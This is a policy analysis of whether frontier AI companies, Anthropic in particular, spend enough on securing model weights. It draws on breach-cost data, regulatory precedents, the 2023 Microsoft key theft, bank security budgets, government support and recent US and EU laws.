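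Critics were not persuaded. Their estimates of how many people the exception covers run from 50 or 100 up to 2,000 or 3,000. Criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using their access, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may not be able to stop a gang that has taken over an engineer's account. The standard also had to last until much more capable models arrived, and those would be worth stealing for other reasons. The timing made some critics suspect that Anthropic couldn't meet the old wording and changed it to avoid breaking its own rule.

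A company can fairly defend changing a voluntary rule late if it wrote the rule before it understood the risk and has since learned that it asked for too much. But outsiders can't distinguish this from a company weakening a rule because it was about to fall short.

In Karnofsky's later account, some people at Anthropic had believed that ASL-3 should stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. According to the changelog, the protection wasn't necessary. Both could be true, but a company that thinks it can't achieve a control has some motive to be less careful in checking whether it needs that control.

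### Version 3 and the strongest security

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Security roughly at SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That level of security would apply to models that could greatly speed up AI research, or that could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert backing to make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

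The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it also promised to do "moonshot" research into resisting the best-resourced attackers, and to keep central records of important development work and have AI search them for signs of theft or misconduct. It will delay development to meet the industry standard if it has a clear lead, or to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures. It will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better measure if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

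*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could use an escape clause to lower them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker protections and raises them if others do the same or if it is well ahead.

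Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which weakened the case for asking everyone to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put some of the strongest protections in place, and Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

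The RAND quotation supports less than it seems to, because it concerns SL5, while the security that Anthropic left to the industry column is roughly SL4. Karnofsky's argument is more relevant. He sees no plausible way to protect weights from state programmes within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that progress would slow about as much. He doesn't think Anthropic should do either unilaterally. He also says the old rules pressured staff to conclude that models were less capable than they might be, because concluding otherwise could have forced a pause.

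Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because he thinks Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter under Karnofsky's post had told Anthropic employees for years that no such company could withstand state hackers, and says they dismissed him and told him the company was on track. In his view the goal was never achievable and Anthropic's failure was to promise it, which is a criticism of the company's judgement more than of its spending.

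Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already allowed weaker protection if competitors didn't keep up.

Anthropic has written down the level of security it thinks the world needs at certain levels of capability, but has declined to promise that level alone. This is unusually good evidence about underinvestment, because a company whose own interest matched society's would have no need to separate what it recommends from what it promises. It doesn't prove that Anthropic underspent in 2026, since the stricter recommendations apply only once models reach those capabilities. It does suggest that the company expects to face a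 gap between the two, and doesn't expect to close it unless it gets help or other companies do the same.

### Unwilling to pay, or unable to buy?

Karnofsky's argument falls between these two explanations. If a long pause would make state-proof security possible, then Anthropic could achieve it by pausing. Refusing to pause counts as underinvestment if the delay would harm society less than the thefts it prevented would have. People who trust the company's rivals less will think the delay too harmful.

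Better evidence is possible for smaller items, such as the limits on outgoing traffic. If a supplier sells suitable hardware at a known price and Anthropic still enforces the limits in the network, it is unwilling to pay. If nobody makes hardware that works at the scale of a frontier model, Anthropic can't buy it. As of 2025, Brundage put confidential computing, which keeps data protected even while a chip is using it, in the second group because it didn't yet work for the largest models in ordinary use. He doesn't accept that protection is impossible in general, since organisations already guard cryptographic keys worth billions of dollars that billions of people rely on every day.

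An outside offer to pay for security equipment would also help identify the obstacle. If the company still refused to install it, the reason would be lost speed or staff resistance. A legal requirement that applied to every developer would test whether competition was holding companies back. Companies that met it within a few months would have shown that they could have done so earlier, while those that spent heavily and still failed would have a much stronger case that they were unable to comply. Anthropic's promise about competitors' measures provides a similar, smaller test the next time a rival announces a better measure.

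A company that can't buy protection today may have been unwilling to start on it two years ago. Anthropic's log records the launch of its moonshot security projects in April 2026, more than two and a half years after it published its first policy. Earlier work may well have gone unannounced, but if there was none, the company can't do some things in time now because it started late.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would cost fairly little and let outsiders see whether a missed goal came from lack of effort or from a problem that effort couldn't solve. The most useful evidence would be a list of the security team's requests, showing which ones managers refused and the price and expected delay of each. A trusted reviewer could read the list in private and publish only how many requests the company refused because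 of money, how many because of the delay, and how many because nobody knew how to build what the team wanted.

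## Do firms in other industries underspend on security?

Some firms do, at least if harm to other people is counted. A typical breach costs a company less than 1% of its annual revenue, so modest spending on security often makes business sense. Governments have regulated security mostly where an attack could hurt many outsiders, such as at nuclear plants, but there is little evidence on how much their rules improved it. The closest case to a frontier AI developer is Microsoft, which had plenty of money and still failed to keep Chinese spies out of US officials' email.

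### What breaches cost the companies they hit

In 2016 Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, published a study of about 12,000 cyber incidents at American companies. The data came from Advisen, which tracks corporate losses for insurers, and covered incidents ranging from leaked customer records to stolen intellectual property. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost at about $200,000, roughly what a typical company then spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue, while fraud costs businesses about 5%, by an estimate Romanosky cited. He concluded that companies had no strong incentive to spend more, and that they might already be doing the right thing.

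Breaches have become more expensive since then. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which the US government's cybersecurity agency sponsored, uses a later version of the same database, with more than 150,000 incidents. Adjusted for inflation, the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. As a share of revenue, it rose from 0.08% to 0.65%, which is still small.

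Losses in insurance claims are smaller than those in Cyentia's data. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 paid claims in the United States for incidents between 2019 and October 2025. The median was $83,000, or about $283,000 for companies with more than $250 million in revenue. The difference is probably due in part to Cyentia's use of public records, which omit many small incidents. The claims figures are also a lower limit on losses, because insurers cap their payments and Verizon excludes reputational damage.

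These medians can mislead a company that is deciding how much to spend. The average loss is a better guide because it accounts for rare disasters. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss in Cyentia's data is about $600,000, but the average is $14 million. A typical firm has a 9.3% chance of an incident in the next year. With the median, its expected loss is about $56,000 a year, and Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit would allow at most $21,000 of extra spending. With the average, the limit is about $480,000. The average mixes giant companies with small ones, so no single firm should use it without adjusting it. But a "typical" cost of $200,000 understates how much security spending is in a company's own interest.

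Large companies can usually absorb even a bad breach. Among those with revenue above $10 billion, the median loss was $2.2 million, and one incident in 20 cost more than $266 million, which is less than 3% of revenue for any company in this group. But in an earlier Cyentia study of the 103 largest incidents since 2015, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 28% cost more than $100 million and five companies lost more than $1 billion each.

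Romanosky told eWeek that he counted only documented costs and left out reputation and brand. Deloitte tried to include lost customers, intellectual property and brand value, and estimated $150 million per incident, 750 times his figure. Neither estimate is much use for a frontier AI developer, because Romanosky's omits the loss of a lead over competitors, which is probably the largest cost of a stolen model, and Deloitte's depends on guesses about that kind of loss.

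### Share prices after a breach

Share prices should reflect some of these missing costs, since a breach that drives away customers makes a company worth less. To measure this, researchers compare a share's movement around the day a breach is reported with its expected movement, given the rest of the market. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, did this for 119 listed North American companies that had incidents between 2012 and 2022. Over three days, the shares fell an average of 0.89% more than expected.

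That fall was highly significant by the usual statistical test, as in much of the earlier research. But share prices swing more than usual around news of a breach, and breached companies tend to be similar, so their shares often move together. After correcting for both problems, Celeny and colleagues could no longer distinguish the average fall from chance.

Some breaches do seem to hurt shareholders. Incidents in which data leaked cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, and health care companies lost 5.2%. Ransomware attacks had no clear effect. Gordon, Loeb and others found a similar pattern two decades earlier, with clear losses only when intruders reached confidential information. Across 63 studies covering almost 21,000 breach announcements, the drop is significant, so the corrected result may not settle the question.

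For an AI developer worth $1 trillion, a 1.3% fall would be $13 billion, about a quarter of the $50 billion loss in the earlier worked example. Under the same formula, that smaller loss would justify about $310 million of extra security spending instead of $800 million. The comparison is loose, because few if any of these breaches involved something as central to the company as a frontier model is to an AI developer. Still, it suggests that investors' reactions alone won't lead developers to spend much more on security.

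### Costs that fall on other people

In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. But he objects that Romanosky's figures leave out the costs to everyone else, which he calls a significant market failure that governments need to address.

Suppose a breach exposes the records of 100,000 people, and each spends two hours changing passwords and checking bank statements. If their time is worth $20 an hour, they lose $4 million, while the company loses $200,000. A company that spends the right amount on security for its shareholders could therefore still be spending far too little to protect its customers. Lawsuits make the company bear some of its customers' losses, and Romanosky counted legal costs, but few people sue over two lost hours.

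Romanosky's study therefore can't settle whether companies underspend by the social test, because it measures only the harm to the companies themselves. Schneier doesn't settle it either, because he gives no estimate of the harm to others. In the externality model, the answer depends heavily on how large that harm is.

### When overseers decided the market wasn't enough

In some industries, governments or industry bodies have judged that companies wouldn't protect themselves well enough without rules. Mitch and colleagues reviewed seven such US regimes for RAND, choosing ones that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether companies had to take part. All seven applied mainly to organisations outside government, as rules for AI companies would. The table shows the reasoning behind six of them.

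| Industry | Why overseers stepped in | How they changed companies' incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A release of radiation could hurt the public more than the operator | The regulator can suspend or revoke a plant's licence, and it publishes violations |
| Chemicals | More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk site | Sites had to carry out approved security plans, until the legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
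| Health care | Thieves repeatedly stole patients' records | Fines, prison in the worst cases, and a public list of breaches that affect more than 500 people |
| Electricity | One careless utility can destabilise the whole grid | Voluntary standards at first, then penalties after a 2005 law |
| Payment cards | Fraud spread through the weakest merchants | The card industry wrote its own standard and checks whether companies meet it |
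| Classified government work | The government wanted contractors to protect its secrets | Companies that comply can win contracts, and those that don't can lose their clearance |

The nuclear and chemical cases are the most relevant to stolen AI models, because most of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company. The contractor rules are weak evidence of underspending, because a government that gives a company secrets can reasonably set conditions even if the company already spends a sensible amount on protecting its own assets.

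There is decent evidence that companies in several of these industries did less than the rules required. Some utilities didn't follow the voluntary electricity standards, and the industry's body asked Congress for the power to penalise them. When health officials began to audit hospitals and insurers instead of relying on self-assessments, they found many lacked basic safeguards. The US Department of Defense had let contractors certify their own security, but in 2019 its auditors found problems such as missing multi-factor authentication. Following such rules is fairly cheap compared with defending against a foreign intelligence service.

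A firm that breaks a security rule may still be spending enough, though, because the rule may require too much. Small health care providers, for example, struggled to complete the risk assessments that the law required, since few of them employed anyone who knew how. Regulators often lacked capacity too. The number of federal investigators for health data fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. The government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

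Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which regimes produced the best security, because companies publish little about how well their defences work. They show that stronger checks and penalties tend to go with better compliance, which may or may not keep out attackers. Their sample also can't show how common underspending is, because it includes only industries where someone had already decided to act. That decision rested on a belief about market forces that may not have been tested.

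Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research and also funds work on AI security, so it had some interest in the question. One of the two peer reviewers was Romanosky, who had suggested in 2016 that companies might not need more pressure.

Retail offers limited evidence that such rules can work. The median loss from a retail breach fell from $6.5 million in 2008 to about $142,000 in 2024, while losses in most other industries rose or held steady. The Cyentia Institute suspects that the payment card standard and the spread of chip cards left thieves with less data worth stealing. But it hasn't tested this explanation, and chip cards could account for most of the fall even if shops' own security didn't improve.

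Nuclear and chemical regulators could point to accidents that had killed people. No theft from an AI company has yet caused comparable harm, so the case for similar rules for AI companies depends on a forecast of such harm.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of the US commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and more than 500 other people. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The mailboxes were on Microsoft's cloud service. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

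The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to issue the digital passes that let people into their accounts. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let passes signed with the key open the mailboxes of companies and governments too. By the end of the board's review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had taken the key.

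Several of the missing precautions look cheap for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large outage and hadn't finished an automatic system to replace them. An alert about old keys could have prevented the intrusion. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as part of a more expensive subscription. The Commerce Department hadn't bought those logs, so its staff couldn't review what the hackers had done.

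The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the intrusion should never have happened. It described a series of decisions that gave security investment and risk management too low a priority. In January 2024, while the review was under way, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had got into its corporate email.

Microsoft's competitors had done better in the same market. Google rebuilt its identity system after a Chinese hacking campaign hit it in 2009, and at least one large cloud company already used each of the main technical measures that the board recommended. Google improved without a law requiring it to, which gives sceptics of regulation a fair point, but it had been a victim itself, whereas the 2023 theft mainly hurt Microsoft's customers. Microsoft also fell behind for more than a decade without losing much business, and its revenue grew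 16% in the year after the intrusion.

Microsoft responded with a programme called the Secure Future Initiative, which it announced in November 2023 and expanded in May 2024, a month after the board's report came out. In May it also tied part of senior executives' pay to security. It later said the programme had taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. If each engineer cost $300,000 a year, their time came to more than $9 billion, or almost 4% of Microsoft's annual revenue. The increase in security spending was probably smaller, since some of those engineers would have done similar work anyway.

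Microsoft clearly had enough money for security, since it pledged $20 billion for cybersecurity in the same year that it stopped replacing the keys. It had put reliable service and new features ahead of work that customers wouldn't notice. The board recommended that managers consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially, which would mostly mean delays and lost sales rather than a larger security budget.

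It's harder to say how much outside pressure mattered. The programme began less than three months after the government announced the review, but the theft had already embarrassed Microsoft, and the company might have acted without an inquiry. There is better evidence that pressure helped prompt Microsoft to correct its public explanation of the theft. Microsoft published the explanation in September 2023 and soon learned that it was probably wrong, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board had asked about it repeatedly. The board can no longer apply such pressure in the same way, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

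The programme's results are also uncertain. In July 2025, Chinese hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into organisations that ran it on their own servers. SharePoint is a different product from the cloud identity system, where the programme concentrated its effort, so the attack doesn't show that the programme failed there.

Like Microsoft, frontier AI developers have plenty of cash and strong reasons to ship products quickly. But a developer whose model weights are stolen loses its own property, so it bears more of the loss than Microsoft did when a stolen signing key unlocked other people's secrets. That should give developers a stronger reason to spend on security.

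### What banks and other companies spend

Banks have a reputation for taking security seriously, and they face some of the same attackers. North Korea's Lazarus Group was one of the three groups behind the most incidents at financial firms in 2024. Yet a typical financial firm has a 6.8% chance of an incident in a year, compared with 11.2% for a typical manufacturer. The Cyentia Institute suggests that large security budgets may help explain why the financial sector's incident rate has fallen.

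Few banks publish those budgets, and the best-known figures are several years old. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, wrote in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said in 2021 that his bank spent more than $1 billion. The table compares these figures with two surveys and applies each share to Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $67.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

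| Benchmark | Security as a share of revenue | The same share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms, Deloitte and FS-ISAC survey, 2020 | 0.48% | $325 million |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2019 | about 0.55% | $370 million |
| Companies in many industries, IANS and Artico Search survey, 2024 | 0.69% | $470 million |
| Bank of America, 2021 | about 1.1% | $760 million |

The survey figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Security chiefs choose whether to answer, and those with well-run departments may be more willing to. Companies differ in whether they count the salaries of engineers who build secure products. Averaging percentages also gives a small firm as much weight as a giant one, and small firms often spend a larger share because some costs don't shrink with size. The sponsors may also gain when companies worry that their budgets are below average, since Deloitte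 sells security consulting and Artico Search recruits security executives.

All four benchmarks fall within the earlier estimate for Anthropic of 0.3% to 3.5% of revenue. The company therefore probably isn't spending unusually little compared with ordinary businesses, though at the bottom of that range it would be spending a smaller share than every benchmark in the table.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much an AI company has to protect. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, about 14 times its annual revenue, while large banks are usually worth less than five times theirs. If Anthropic and a large bank each spent 1% of revenue on security, the bank would be spending roughly three times as much relative to its value. Anthropic's revenue is also growing so fast that a fixed security budget equal to 1% of revenue in January could be well under 0.5% by December.

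Banks also have different incentives. When thieves take money from customers' accounts, the bank often has to repay it, so its losses track its customers' losses fairly closely. Regulators also inspect its defences. A bank's security budget therefore already reflects outside pressure that AI companies have only begun to face, and it pays for protection against thefts that would cost the bank money straight away. An AI company that spent the same percentage on security could still be spending far too little to protect itself against a state that wants to copy a model secretly.

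## What do governments spend and contribute?

The US and British governments spend heavily on cybersecurity, but neither seems to publish how much it spends helping AI companies resist theft, which is probably little. Most of the money protects the governments' own systems and essential services, and a much smaller amount pays for testing AI models. The most important help against foreign spies might not cost much, because it is largely secret information and legal powers that companies can't buy. Laws can also push companies to spend more on security at no public expense, but the fines in California and New York are far too small to do that.

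### Three kinds of spending

Totals for government spending on "AI security" often mix three things: protecting government systems, testing AI models, and helping AI companies keep thieves out.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. It had 2,389 staff in January 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA staff had left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office, although the agency planned to hire 300.

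The administration wants to cut CISA's funding further in fiscal year 2027, by $386 million according to MeriTalk or about $700 million according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The figures may differ because they use different baselines. The plan would remove 120 of the 145 positions in the division that runs CISA's voluntary partnerships and shares information with outsiders. AI companies seeking CISA's help would probably have dealt with that division.

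The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, has an AI Security Center whose budget is secret, like most of the NSA's spending. In spring 2026, the centre was due to provide most of the technical expertise for a task force putting commercial AI models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. This is mainly work on the government's own systems, but it could teach the NSA something about guarding model weights if the models run on government machines.

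The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly called CAISI, tests frontier models. It receives $10 million a year and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends $10 million on computing in a little over two hours. A House bill would double the centre's budget, and the bill's sponsor thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

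Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer's earlier article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. It adds that safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Tests like these can show how dangerous a stolen model would be, and so how much protection it needs, but they don't prevent theft.

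The FBI's counter-intelligence work is probably the largest American contribution to protecting AI companies from theft. A Senate bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the bureau $11.5 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the money also has to pay for work on gangs, fraud and terrorism. People outside the government can't tell how much of it would go to protecting AI companies. One dollar in a thousand would be $11.5 million.

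In Britain, the equivalent help would come from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and appears to have no published budget of its own. The centre works with the AI Security Institute, and in 2023 it published joint guidelines with CISA on developing AI systems securely. Any company can use the guidelines for free, but they don't provide help against a particular spy.

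| Organisation | Main work | Latest public figure |
|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Protecting federal systems and essential services | 2,389 staff in January 2026 |
| NSA AI Security Center (US) | Securing AI that the government uses | No public budget |
| CAISSI (US) | Testing AI models | $10 million a year |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Testing AI models | Roughly $60 million to $80 million a year |
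| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Defending public bodies and businesses | No separate public budget |

None of these figures gives a separate amount for protecting model weights or algorithmic secrets, so adding them up would be almost useless for estimating how much help AI companies get.

### What companies can't buy

Intelligence agencies sometimes learn through spying that a foreign service has recruited someone at a company or found a way into a particular make of router. Security firms sell warnings too, but they can't intercept a foreign government's messages. Janet Egan of CNAS, a Washington think tank, writes in its commentary *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies lack the threat intelligence to respond proportionately to sophisticated adversaries. She wants government help to reach the owners of AI data centres as well as developers.

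A specific warning from a government agency can save a company a lot of money. Suppose a thorough investigation of one employee costs $20,000 (an invented figure). Investigating all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would cost about $106 million. If an agency could say that the spy was one of 50 people on a certain team, the investigation would cost $1 million. But agencies often withhold details that could reveal their sources, and a company told only that "a foreign state is interested in your staff" learns very little. Someone at the company also needs a security clearance to receive the classified version of a warning.

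Counter-intelligence means finding and stopping foreign spies, and it depends on powers that private firms don't have. A company can search its own offices and dismiss an employee, but it can't get a warrant, search a home or make an arrest, as the FBI can. In October 2026 the FBI arrested the OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device. Prosecutors say the device was wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in a room where executives discussed unpublished research and product plans, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, but he didn't say a state was behind it.

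The FBI has many other companies to protect. Arnold quotes its former director as saying it had to open a new China-related investigation every 12 hours, or about 730 a year across the whole economy. Arnold also complains that arrests come after the spies have got in.

Companies can check an applicant's references and criminal record themselves. A government can also compare the applicant with intelligence files, ask about foreign contacts under threat of prosecution for lying, and keep checking for years. Government vetting would help most with people who already have access to model weights, whom Anthropic leaves out of its security standard. It wouldn't work as well for the many researchers who aren't US citizens, and hackers also target the files. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

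State-level testing is easier to buy, since companies can hire former government hackers to attack their systems. A government team has some advantages over them, including secret knowledge of flaws in common products and experience with unusual physical methods. Arnold describes one such method, from a report by the firm Gladstone AI, in which attackers work out the structure of a small AI model from the power its hardware uses. But if the team gets in through a secret flaw, the agency may not want to explain how, because it could no longer use the flaw for its own spying once the company fixed it. Without that explanation, the company would know that it was vulnerable but not what to fix.

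### Offers since the 2025 Action Plan

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that intelligence agencies, the defence and homeland security departments, and the Commerce Department's AI centre work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. The plan gave no budget or deadline for this recommendation.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), says that US policy is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not instruct any agency to help developers guard their model weights. It tells agencies to defend their own systems, creates a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and sets up a voluntary process for the government to examine powerful models before release. The clearinghouse could help protect weights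 indirectly, because AI companies run much of the same software as everyone else. The order also prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would cover some thefts of weights after they happened.

According to *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, from the openly partisan newsletter Amuse on X, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were extracting American AI capabilities on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. A public warning reaches every developer, including small ones with no contacts in Washington, but the thieves can read it too, so it can't include much that would help a company catch them.

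Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The audits could cover security against theft, but the published summary focuses on how models behave. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*), so a company could ignore them with little consequence.

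In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. One of its priorities is incident reporting, and it is considering making reports mandatory. If the rules covered stolen weights, companies could no longer count on a theft staying secret, though they would still report only the thefts they noticed.

Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that in December 2026 Rosen was still asking for classified threat assessments for the companies, and Anthropic was asking for continued cooperation with governments. The Action Plan had recommended much the same thing more than 16 months earlier. Either most of the help hadn't arrived, or it wasn't enough, or agencies were giving it in secret and Rosen wanted more. Neuberger emphasized compulsion more.

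According to ProtoThema, the NSA warned that week that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, although officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy who stole such a discovery might use it to read the government's own messages. If officials believe that, they have a more direct reason to protect the companies, one that doesn't depend on forecasts about future AI.

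Governments could provide some useful help at almost no cost. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, says companies need clear guidance on which threat information they can share with each other under antitrust and export law. They also want to know when information they voluntarily give an agency could become public. Until a company's lawyers have those answers, they may well tell it to keep quiet about an attack, even if its security team wants to warn a competitor. Meserole says many developers already have voluntary channels to the government, and thinks improving those would be faster than creating new ones.

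### What the law requires

A government can also give companies a reason to spend more on security by making poor security more expensive. Two American states and the European Union have laws relevant to model weights.

| Law | Duty that covers model weights | Dates | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers how the company secures unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
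| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

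SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a framework how they guard unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, but it sets no minimum standard for that protection. A company can comply even if it openly plans to stop criminals but not governments. If it makes a significant change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign agency could therefore copy a model and use it for spying, and the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that rule.

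The EU's duty is broader, though the regulator has a lot of discretion over what counts as "adequate". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they name the kinds of attackers their security should stop, including insiders. Anthropic's standard excludes insiders with access to weights, so a European regulator might reasonably question whether it is adequate.

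A $1 million fine is trivial beside the cost of strong security. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much every eight minutes. Its total security spending is probably at least $200 million, and moving all its research and training into restricted clusters could cost about $3.9 billion a year. An EU fine of 3% of its annualised revenue would be about $2 billion, roughly half the yearly cost of those clusters. The real maximum would be a good deal lower, because the EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover and Anthropic is growing so fast.

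The Gordon–Loeb formula from the private calculation shows that fining developers when their weights are stolen would do little to prevent theft. In that calculation, a developer that stood to lose $8 billion from a theft chose to spend $200 million on security and accept a 5% chance of losing its weights. If every theft also brought a $1 million fine, it would spend only about $25,000 more. A $2 billion fine would raise its spending by nearly $50 million and cut the chance of theft to about 4.5%. These estimates assume that the regulator hears about every theft and always imposes the maximum fine, but it wouldn't hear about a theft if a state stole the weights and kept quiet.

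Fines are much more effective if they punish missing safeguards before anything goes wrong. Suppose a safeguard costs $400 million a year, and a regulator can fine a company $2 billion for each year it goes without. The company should then buy the safeguard if the chance of getting caught is more than one in five, even if nobody ever tries to steal its weights. With a $1 million fine, the safeguard wouldn't be worth buying even if getting caught were certain. Regulators therefore need both large fines and good inspections, and the fines in California and New York are too small, however good their inspections are.

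A law requiring good security also reduces the competitive disadvantage of spending on it, because competitors have to comply too. This may explain why a company would ask to be regulated. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for American law to require strong protection for model weights, regular testing by friendly attackers, and work with the government against major threats. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement that it couldn't commit on its own to the strongest protections. A large company might also want expensive rules because they give it an advantage over smaller companies, which can't cope with them as easily.

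### Should the public be involved?

Anthropic has plenty of cash, so taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay for its security. They probably shouldn't pay for equipment or ordinary staff. It's harder to object to government help that the company can't buy at any price. If an agency already knows that an employee is working for a foreign intelligence service, telling the company costs taxpayers little and could prevent harm to many other people.

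Governments can also charge for some of what they provide. If a background check cost $6,000, checking everyone at Anthropic would cost about $32 million, which the company could easily pay. Arnold would treat government spending on security as a "strategic co-investment" that strengthens the leading companies financially. Opponents of subsidies worry about something close to this, and he doesn't say why such wealthy firms would need the money.

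The government might also want something in return. An agency that vets a company's researchers and inspects its servers has a lot of power over it, and recent events are a reason for concern. In April 2026, the White House removed the new head of the Commerce Department's AI centre, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer says people attribute this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Officials there have since had to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warns that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy over consumer protection and civil rights.

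Good rules could limit this risk. Amodei wants the government's power to block models restricted to four specific dangers, with protection against political favouritism. Security help could be limited in a similar way, so that an agency advising a company on spies had no say over which models it could release. Britain is already closer to this, since its AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers. The secrecy could also be narrow, covering details such as which building holds a model's weights but not what the model can do, which matters much more to the public. Arnold, who has written at length about the harm of excessive government secrecy, would keep light disclosure rules for low-risk models. But he wants to classify the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, which would end much open discussion of AI research.

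Sharing secrets with a government also creates another place to steal them from. The June executive order requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk when agencies get early access to models. But the government's own personnel records have been stolen, so it can't expect companies to trust those safeguards without evidence. The safest arrangement is probably for officials to test models on the company's machines and keep no copy of the weights.

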